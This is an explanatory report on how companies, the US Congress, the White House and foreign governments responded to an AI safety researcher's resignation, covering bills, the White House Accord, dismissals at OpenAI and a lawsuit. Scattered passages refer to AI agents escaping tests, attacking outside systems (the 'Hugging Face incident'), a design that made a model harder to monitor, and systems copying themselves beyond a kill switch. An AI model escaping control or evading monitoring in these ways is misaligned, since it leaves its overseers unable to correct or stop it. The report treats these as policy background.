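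The foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The published terms do not explicitly mention halting a training run. This omission could be important because the Hugging Face incident began with research models that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee could argue that stopping a run is a way to reduce risk, but the company might dispute that.

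The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust because it can replace the company's whole board, while the trust can replace only a majority of Anthropic's. But the foundation is less independent, because most of its directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began. A director who has approved a risky project in one role is unlikely to stop it in the other. The 2025 terms gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board, including the safety committee's chair.

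Formal authority also has practical limits. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal right to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, but nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Anthropic's trustees might face the same problem if they removed a popular chief executive over a pause that most of the staff opposed.

The clearest change at OpenAI after the thread came the next day, when Paul Christiano joined the board and the safety committee. He brings the committee expertise in alignment that Anthropic's trust lacks, although he cannot halt a model alone. OpenAI must have begun arranging the appointment before Coxon posted, because choosing a director takes more than a day.

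### OpenAI's planned share sale

OpenAI's share sale could put its safety conditions at risk. In June, Fortune (2026) interviewed Fried, a governance expert, about the removal of the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement. He thought the removal mattered little, because the attorneys general still required the foundation to focus on safety and the foundation kept its veto on safety questions. He was more worried about the sale, and would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement if investors valued the company less because of its structure.

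That would matter more than a new director, since the agreement is the main outside constraint on how OpenAI governs itself. OpenAI cannot loosen it alone. Two elected officials would have to agree, and to justify doing so to a public that has become more interested in AI safety. OpenAI was still preparing the sale when Coxon resigned.

### Why did OpenAI fire three safety researchers?

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the end of September. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, when OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. They published a letter on 8 October, and OpenAI defended the dismissals at greater length the next day.

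Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and the letter itself give the researchers' side:

- **Korbak** was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Wang** says the reason given was that she had read an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access to the account for recruiting. By her account, she later asked the IT department to remove the access, which it failed to do, and when she opened a sensitive message by accident she told the executive within minutes.
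- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations of its information policies. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. The company explained that its work depends on being able to trust its staff, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not publish details of any violation.

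The accounts are partly compatible. An employee can break a rule on confidential information while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. Korbak and colleagues concede that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, and say that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they stood. OpenAI has a strong case if he broke a clear written rule, but Korbak does if managers tightened an unclear rule afterwards.

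Dated copies of the policies and a comparison with employees who shared similar material and kept their jobs would help to settle this. OpenAI holds both kinds of evidence. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the case shows how AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. But OpenAI may have good reasons for silence, since employers rarely publish personnel files and doing so could expose it to a lawsuit.

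The three deny rumours that they leaked information to The Information, a technology news site, for a 1 September article about whether a technique behind the Astra model made the model harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their efforts to agree limits on such designs with other companies. They also deny an allegation about sharing a board-level memo, and say OpenAI never raised that allegation with them.

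### Can staff still raise concerns?

The dismissals could discourage employees from speaking even if OpenAI acted fairly. A researcher who does not know which conversation got Korbak fired cannot tell which conversations are safe, and the simplest precaution is to talk to outsiders less. This would hurt outside evaluation in particular, because even an inspector with on-site access depends on employees to explain what the records mean.

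Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied abandoning its commitment. Clear rules would place little burden on the company and would also protect it, because it could show which rule an employee had broken.

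The question was still open at the end of October. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats sent Altman a nonbinding letter asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on models in place until independent oversight existed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars the leading AI developers from punishing staff who handle serious risks if they report a grave danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can act on it. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The law does not list outside evaluators among the protected recipients, so it probably would not cover what Korbak told METR. It also would not protect a current employee who posted a warning on X, as Coxon did.

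Rules about shares can silence former employees as well. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents let it cancel the vested shares of departing employees who refused to sign an agreement that included a promise not to criticise it. OpenAI dropped those terms after they became public. Coxon criticised OpenAI while he still owned its shares, which suggests he did not expect to lose them. He lost his Anthropic shares under a vesting rule that applies equally to people who leave without criticising the company.

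### Which changes began before the thread?

Months before Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to go public and give its founders extra voting power. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for the share sale. Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported the voting plan on 19 August, citing The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, whose sources said the purpose was to insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

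| Change | Planned before 8 September? | Does it bind the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share sale | Yes | Yes, by creating legal duties to public investors |
| Founders' 50.1% vote | Yes, although the exact figure emerged later | Yes, through the Class F share |
| Employees' Class E votes | Unclear; press reports mention them by 25 September | Yes, on limited matters |
| Christiano's appointment at OpenAI | Almost certainly | He has a vote but cannot act alone |
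| Altman's promise of access for evaluators | Unclear; METR had already worked at OpenAI in August | No |
| OpenAI's dismissals | Unclear | They ended three jobs but set no published rule |

No one involved appears to have named Coxon as the cause of any of these changes, and Korbak and colleagues do not mention him in their letter. He could most plausibly have influenced the employees' shares, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described on 25 September as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Staff had begun agreeing with him in public seventeen days earlier, and Anthropic might have added the shares to reassure them. But by 25 September it was already asking shareholders to approve the whole structure, and lawyers usually need more than seventeen days to design a new class of stock.

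## How did Congress and the White House respond?

Dozens of members of Congress called for action within three days of Coxon's thread, but no federal law on frontier AI had followed by early December. President Trump at first played down the danger, then signed a voluntary safety agreement with six companies on 29 September. Neither branch required any company to train its models more slowly.

### The first remarks

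Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had the most surprising early reaction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes him as one of Washington's loudest advocates of beating China in AI, yet Lichtenberg quotes him calling the risk "scary as hell". On 9 September Cruz told the television programme *The View* that he found Coxon's comments "highly disturbing", according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). He also recalled Elon Musk putting the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10–20% on Cruz's own podcast in January.

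Cruz had heard a similar warning eight months earlier from the head of a company that builds AI, so Coxon probably gave him more a reason to speak than new information. Cruz's remarks still mattered because he chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees the government department that employs AI safety researchers.

Democrats were blunter. Senator Chris Murphy said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Some Republicans, including Representative Anna Paulina Luna, also wanted urgent action. Luna asked for a special session of Congress on AI.

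The warnings had critics in both parties. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a senior House Democrat who said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and who thought extreme predictions usually damaged the credibility of the person making them. In October the Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei to complain of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's share sale (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*).

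Congressional leaders showed little urgency. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. In the Senate, Cruz's committee had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months, according to a policy analyst quoted by Common Dreams. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for senators instead. Coxon gave his formal testimony to the New York City Council in October.

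### The bill Cruz was negotiating

Cruz worked on a bill with John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, describes what the negotiators were discussing by 14 September:

- AI developers would have a "duty of care", meaning an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.
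- The commerce secretary could ask for proof that they were taking those steps, and could send government auditors to test their products.
- The government could try to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.
- States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain AI risks.

Rozen could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and the bill's strength depends on that word. American courts often explain it with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. In its modern form, a company should take a precaution if:

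*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is how much it reduces the probability of harm, and *L* is the size of the loss. Federal agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they evaluate safety rules. At that value, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $4.4 quadrillion, and a precaution that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth $4.4 billion.

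The formula would therefore demand enormous precautions from a company that accepted Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, and very few from one that considered extinction practically impossible. For the duty to work, legislators would have to list the required precautions or let an official decide them. Courts also usually enforce a duty of care by awarding damages after someone is hurt. That would be useless after an extinction, so the power to demand proof in advance is more important than the duty itself.

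### Did the resignation produce this bill?

The timing makes it doubtful that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the bill. LaCasse (2026), writing for IAPP, a professional association of privacy specialists, cites a report by the news site Semafor that it was. But Gold (2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. Senators from two parties rarely agree on a new regulatory system in a few days, so they had probably been working on it for some time. Cruz had also hoped to hold a committee vote on AI bills in July, according to IAPP.

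Coxon more plausibly increased the pressure to finish. Even that pressure wasn't enough, because the negotiators still disagreed about two large questions.

Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a report that disagreements with Anthropic had held up the bill. One was over how much power the government should have. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose their systems' risks publicly, but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to obtain orders against them. Amodei had said in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models. He could hold that view and still oppose this particular power, but the objection shows that a company can support regulation in general without supporting a specific bill.

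The other question was whether federal law should override state law. Senators had fought over this in 2025, when Cruz backed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, helped lead the opposition to the ban. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that she raised concerns on X about the new bill on 9 September. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that she also published her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, on the same day that a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers.

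On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and many other campaign groups wrote to the Senate's leaders. They asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress (ARI, 2026). They cited the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts", so Coxon was at least part of their case.

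Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz said any markup, the committee session in which members amend and vote on a bill, would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress in January. "I'm frustrated by that," he added.

### The Sanders bill

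Sanders, an independent from Vermont, published a much stronger bill on 23 September with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying such systems. Penalties include up to 20 years in prison in some cases.

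Common Dreams reports that Sanders and Casar announced the proposed ban on superintelligence the week before Coxon resigned. Hajdari (2026) also describes a new push in Congress for such a ban as part of the background to his exit. On 9 September, Sanders promised a pause as well. Accounts of the earlier announcement mention only the ban, so Coxon may have influenced the pause, although Sanders could have already planned both.

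The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Both parts of the definition would be hard to apply. AI already outperforms nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics but is still poor at some ordinary tasks, so a regulator would have to decide which abilities count and which humans to compare it with. The second part describes the danger better, but nobody has a test for whether a system could disempower humanity. Developers might also build such a system without knowing it, since they often discover a model's abilities only after training it.

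The pause could last a long time. Congress passed the law that created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, more than a year after the attacks that prompted it, and built the department mostly from existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have fewer agencies to draw on, and federal rules often take a year or more to write. Sanders might see a long delay as an advantage, but a company could fairly object that the bill sets no deadline for the department to finish.

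Some AI company staff supported the bill by name. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. In supporting the bill, they went further than most signatories of the July letter on pacing, who had asked for a way to slow down and not for a ban.

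Cappelletti reports that the bill was unlikely to pass a Congress where Republicans controlled both chambers and had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

### Blackburn and the kill-switch bills

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had her own AI package before the resignation, as part of her long campaign for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require online platforms to protect children from certain harms. According to IAPP, Cruz was at first wary of the package's chances in the Senate, but later reports said he would back it. Blackburn and Cantwell had led the 2025 vote against the ban on state AI laws. Blackburn's package shows that Republican interest in regulating AI began before Coxon spoke, but that interest came mainly from worries about children and other present harms. Solender and Axios did not quote her in their accounts of lawmakers' first reactions to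 him.

Other members wanted a "kill switch". Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, already had a bill requiring developers to include a way for people to shut down their systems. Moran was cautious in his comments after the thread, stressing that "we need AI to flourish". *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce another kill-switch bill in the Senate on 16 September.

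A kill switch helps a developer keep control of an AI system only if monitoring works and the system has not copied itself to computers outside the developer's reach. OpenAI could already have switched off the Hugging Face agents, but its staff did not know that they needed to. The requirement would still be useful in an emergency if companies test the switch and decide in advance who may use it.

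Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked congressional leaders in mid-September to hold a vote on their AI safety bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). They had worked together on AI safety for several years. In 2025 they proposed making developers submit advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing before release.

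### What did Trump say?

According to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026), President Trump largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering. On 14 September, six days after the thread, he said the government already had adequate powers to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Rozen took this to mean that Trump would not sign a bill with new rules.

The White House's June action against two Anthropic models gave Trump's position some support, because it had shown that the government could stop a released model. But an emergency power is of little use against a danger the government does not know about, such as the unreleased research models behind the Hugging Face incident. The bills under discussion would have given officials regular information through audits, testing or approvals.

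Trump's opposition also meant that a bill might need more votes in Congress. A bill usually needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of delaying a vote indefinitely. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes. Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar could perhaps have gathered 60 votes in the Senate, but overriding a veto would have required large numbers of Republicans to defy Trump.

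By late September, Cappelletti notes, Trump's resistance had put him at odds with Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Trump had presented himself as the industry's ally, but the heads of three leading companies were asking for more government involvement than he wanted.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were five frontier AI companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division) and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build their own models, did not sign.

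The companies made four commitments, and the Hugging Face incident gives a way to judge how useful each might be:

- **Internal controls.** Tighter limits on the agents' shared software store might have stopped the attack at the beginning.
- **Internal oversight.** Better reporting between teams might have alerted OpenAI's leaders to what some staff had noticed in May.
- **Outside audit.** METR's investigators arrived only after the attack. Auditors who were already present might have noticed the warning signs.
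- **Board scrutiny.** Directors can order executives to change course, if someone tells them about a problem in time.

These four commitments are sensible ways to prevent a similar accident. They would do less about the problem Coxon considered most serious, because a company could keep all of them and still train a superintelligence as fast as it liked. They also would not solve the competition-law problem that discourages rivals from agreeing on a slower pace.

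The accord is not legally binding. It creates no regulator and sets no penalty for companies that break their commitments. Existing law may still offer ways to enforce the promises, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over false statements that affect a share price. Either way, someone would have to discover the broken promise and show that it misled people.

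In July 2023, seven AI companies made similar voluntary commitments to President Biden, including a promise to have outside experts test their models before release. Companies expanded their testing afterwards, but each decided how to carry out the commitments, and the commitments did not prevent the incidents of 2026. The accord adds board scrutiny and focuses more on what happens inside the companies, which is an improvement if they follow through.

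Coxon's influence on the accord is hard to isolate. In the three weeks between his thread and the signing, Amodei published his plan for pacing, Altman promised access for evaluators, AI shares fell around the world and the Senate talks stalled. Trump had insisted that existing powers were enough, and his shift to hosting a signing ceremony probably owed more to the companies' public appeals than to Coxon, although Coxon helped create the mood in which they made those appeals. Semafor had reported the Senate stalemate early on the day of the signing, so the accord didn't cause it. The accord could still make a law less likely by letting opponents claim that the problem was already being dealt with.

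### "Super Intelligence"

On the same day, Trump signed an order renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". The new name has no direct effect on safety, and an order cannot amend the many statutes that use the old one.

The new name, Super Intelligence, could cause confusion, though. In the debate over Coxon's warning, superintelligence means something that no company has yet announced building, but the new name covers even an email filter. Someone who hears that Sanders wants to ban superintelligence might reasonably think he wants to ban ChatGPT. A future law or treaty would have to define the system it restricts by its abilities, as the Sanders bill tries to do, rather than by name.

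### China

Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, in keeping with his view of AI as a contest the United States has to win. But at his summit with President Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

The two positions can be reconciled, because a hotline lets each side explain an emergency without giving up anything in the race. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous, and both kept building nuclear weapons for decades.

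The AI version could prevent a serious misunderstanding. If a swarm of agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the US government had attacked it deliberately. US officials could quickly call to explain that the agents had escaped from a test. But this works only if the company has noticed the escape and promptly told its own government. Australia's long wait to hear about the Medicare breach is a reason to doubt that this would happen.

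A hotline also provides no way to verify how either country trains its models, which any agreement to end the global race would require, so on its own it can only help manage the race. It might eventually make such an agreement easier to reach, because officials who exchange reliable information about accidents may come to trust each other with more.

### How much of this did Coxon ask for?

| What Coxon wanted | Closest federal step by early December | What was missing |
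|---|---|---|
| Agreements between American companies to pace development | The White House Accord | Any limit on pace |
| A promise not to speed up recursive self-improvement | The pause in the Sanders bill | Enough votes |
| A way to prevent a global race, perhaps with a temporary ban | The hotline with China | Limits on training, and a way to verify them |
| Domestic regulation | The Senate negotiators' draft and other bills | A law |
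| Decisions made by someone other than a private company | Federal approval or blocking powers in the bills | A law |

The Sanders bill comes closest to the strongest measure in the thread, but it would ban superintelligence permanently, while Coxon raised the possibility of a temporary ban. The accord is at the other extreme, with wide industry support and no restriction on the activity that worried him. The Senate draft was the most serious attempt at something in between. It would have let the government stop a release, but not necessarily a training run, which is the step Coxon asked his former colleagues to think about.

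### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Public Citizen had also signed the September letter asking the Senate for rules. The defendants are all the signatories of the White House Accord except Nvidia. Claims Journal reported the case that month in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*.

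The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. The best known, the Unfair Competition Law, covers practices that are "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent", so a practice can violate it without breaking any other law. It also allows a judge to order a company to stop the practice, which suits plaintiffs who want to prevent a disaster rather than seek compensation afterwards.

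Their most striking evidence is the company leaders' own public warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Those executives would struggle to convince a judge that the danger is absurd. Anthropic's share-sale filing and OpenAI's testimony to the New York City Council contain similar admissions.

The plaintiffs must still show that they have lost money or property, as the Unfair Competition Law requires of private parties who sue. California's Supreme Court made this easier for campaign groups in 2023, when it held that staff time spent responding to a harmful practice could count as such a loss. Judges may also decline to rule on a case under the law if it would require them to set complicated economic policy, and many would rather leave it to legislators to decide whether the country should build superintelligence.

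The companies could also use Anthropic's argument for staying in the race as a defence, and a judge would have to weigh it without any agreed way to measure the risks.

By early December no court had ordered the companies to stop, and a final decision could take years. The case may have more effect before then if it reaches discovery, when each side must hand over documents. Internal messages about extinction risk would help test Coxon's claim that executives admit to more fear in private than in public.

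### After the midterm elections

Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November, and Reuters reported that week that investors were worried about what this meant for data centres. The new members do not take their seats until January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then expires, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

| Proposal | Main effect | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
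| Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar | Duty of care, government testing, power to block releases | Stalled on 29 September; markup possible after the election |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence ban, pause, new department | Published on 23 September |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | AI safety rules | Sponsors asking for a vote in mid-September |
| Lieu and Moran | Kill switch | Introduced in the House before the thread |
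| Kennedy | Kill switch | Planned for introduction on 16 September |
| Blackburn | Broad package including children's online safety | No committee vote scheduled in the summer |

Every bill already introduced was still formally pending in early December but would expire in about four weeks if not passed. The Senate negotiators' draft was the most likely to advance because the majority leader and the committee chairman supported it. Amodei's five principles for a federal law were published on 30 November, too late to have much influence before the deadline, and will matter more in the next Congress.

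Someone else will probably have to lead the push for Blackburn's package. She ran for governor of Tennessee, and within a week of the election Republicans were competing to succeed her in the Senate. *Thune denies meddling in shadow contest to replace Blackburn in Senate* (Sivak and Touchberry, 2026) reports that Thune denied trying to influence the choice.

Many Democrats had said in September that they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Lieu had privately suggested the same to his party's House leaders. Most of Solender's sources thought the idea had a decent chance, although some members feared it would take work from existing committees. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not yet decided whether to support it.

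A House majority can create a select committee without Trump's signature or 60 votes in the Senate, and can give it the power to summon executives and demand documents. Investigations are therefore much more likely than new laws in 2027. Trump keeps his veto until January 2029, and *AI 2027* now forecasts that AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers before then.

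## How did governments outside the United States respond?

Britain, Coxon's home country, debated his warning at length, though several of the British proposals that made news in September predated the thread. The British government refused to ban superintelligence, but by the end of November it was proposing an international agreement to keep AI under human control. Canada's AI minister followed the story closely and offered reassurance.

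### Britain before the thread

In *Artificial intelligence update*, Kanishka Narayan (2026), the UK minister for AI, told Parliament on 7 September about the summer's incidents with AI agents. He thought existing security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, but warned that capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to control them. He said no country could deal with such risks alone. The government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build a team that responds to incidents involving agents.

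One of the incidents happened at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, so a state testing body can have the same trouble containing agents as the companies it checks. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. It stopped the work, investigated and published the results.

Some members of Parliament already doubted that voluntary rules were enough. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) to ask whether the companies' commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident. She also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying job at Anthropic while chairing a public body that funds AI research.

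As early as 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the government about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Among the reactions to Coxon, Lichtenberg lists a Labour MP's proposal to ban "out-of-control" model development. Lichtenberg does not name the MP, but the description fits Alex Sobel, who introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. If Lichtenberg meant Sobel, the proposal was not a reaction to Coxon. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported the government's refusal almost eleven hours before Coxon's first post, and Sobel had announced the bill in a PoliticsHome article before September.

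TIME covered the British bill and an American one in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), nearly eight hours before the thread. The bills were separate and their sponsors did not issue a joint call, but the bills were linked through ControlAI, a campaign group. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the British bill and was working with legislators in other countries.

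The American bill came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. On 3 September, Sanders's office announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the bill would include both the ban and the pause, and would direct the United States to seek international agreements. Coxon therefore did not inspire either measure.

Sobel told the Commons that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The government replied that a ban was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower national security measures. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, because ministers control most of Parliament's time.

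On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to change his mind. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also wanted Britain to pursue a treaty when it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The government again declined to support the bill, whose second reading, the first full debate, was due on 13 November.

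Lichtenberg also mentions, again without giving a name, a former Treasury minister who called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. The government's clearest reply to that idea came after Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer who had signed the letter to Burnham, asked what discussions ministers were having about regulating superintelligence internationally. The Foreign Office's written answer on 28 September described a British-chaired network that includes the United States and the EU, and information-sharing between testing institutes, but it mentioned no treaty talks.

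### What British politicians said about Coxon

Narayan responded directly to Coxon at the Labour Party conference in late September. He told Fortune that when people in the labs say they are very worried, "you have to take that seriously". But he was more concerned about cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that exceed their instructions. He thought the "logical loops" needed to turn these into an existential danger were "quite significant and severe" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*).

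This is close to Gary Marcus's position. It also explains the government's choices, since better defences help against every danger on Narayan's list, while a ban on superintelligence targets the danger he found least convincing.

Coxon had more influence on Parliament's committees. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, invited him to give evidence and summoned AISI for 13 October. His letter to AISI cited the resignation and warnings from Amodei and Altman. Asked what Britain could do if a company ignored safety warnings and released a dangerous model, Byrne said, "We don't think the ..." (Koopman, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*).

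Koopman also reports that Coxon told the BBC there was a "strong chance" of everyone dying very soon unless AI development slowed down. That is much more alarming than the 10% chance over ten years he gave TMZ, and makes Narayan's scepticism easier to understand.

The UK Parliament's human rights committee called for a comprehensive AI bill on 14 September. The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026) presents the call as following the panic about extinction. The call did come after the panic, but Coxon probably did not prompt it, because such committees usually take evidence for months before they report.

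| Proposal | Who made it | Before the thread? | Government's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban superintelligence in Britain | Sobel | Yes | Rejected |
| Seek a worldwide ban by treaty | Sobel; later the 70 MPs and peers | Yes | No commitment; proposed a milder agreement in November |
| Regulate superintelligence internationally | Goldsmith, in a question | No | Deferred |
| Replace voluntary commitments with law | Onwurah raised it; Byrne favoured it | Onwurah, yes | Exploring narrow measures |

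### Burnham's "Manchester Compact"

Burnham sounded more worried by the end of November than his AI minister had in September. In a speech to the United Nations, the minister had called the frontier labs a "multiplier of risk" and offered Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November, Burnham told senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself "without human direction", which he called a "dangerous tipping point" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*).

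His proposed remedy was an agreement at the G20, the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, lists four "guardrails":

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

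None of these guardrails limits how fast companies may improve their models. Burnham named recursive self-improvement as the danger, but a company could fully comply with the second and third guardrails while automating its research as quickly as possible. The first might restrain such a company, depending on what counts as being able to step in. AISI was to publish proposed standards before the G20 met in Miami, and those will show whether the compact has any force.

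Burnham did not mention Coxon in the announcement. He cited conversations with AISI and the heads of AI labs, including calls two days earlier with Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He also referred to a recent attack on Britain's welfare department, which he suspected AI tools had made possible. The conversations and the attack explain his change of tone more directly than Coxon's September thread does, although Coxon had helped make this a subject that a prime minister had to address.

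### Canada

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence, commented within a day. *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that his government was closely following the situation at Anthropic. A week later, the news agency published *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (The Canadian Press, 2026), an explainer on the debate and Canada's place in it.

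By November, Solomon was himself expressing concern about the "frontier of AI". He said the government's first priority was "Canadian safety", including the safety of children, privacy and data (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*). These priorities mostly concern harms from products people already use. A privacy law can reduce some of those harms, but it would not stop an American company from losing control of an unreleased model.

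Canada's earlier bill for a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Canada has had an AI safety institute since 2024, so like Britain it can study frontier models but has little power over the companies that build them.

### The United Nations and China

In the week of the resignation, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" around the safety of AI "before it is too late". Huamani reports the appeal as part of a wider call for caution and does not link it to Coxon, so only the timing suggests a connection. Later that month, on the day Sanders published his bill, technology chief executives also urged the UN to act (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

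China reportedly responded to Amodei's essay on pacing, which had proposed that democracies coordinate first and then negotiate with authoritarian states. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The quotation comes from *AI Bill* (2026) in Stanisland Magazine, an arts and culture outlet, so the exact wording needs checking against the ministry's own record.

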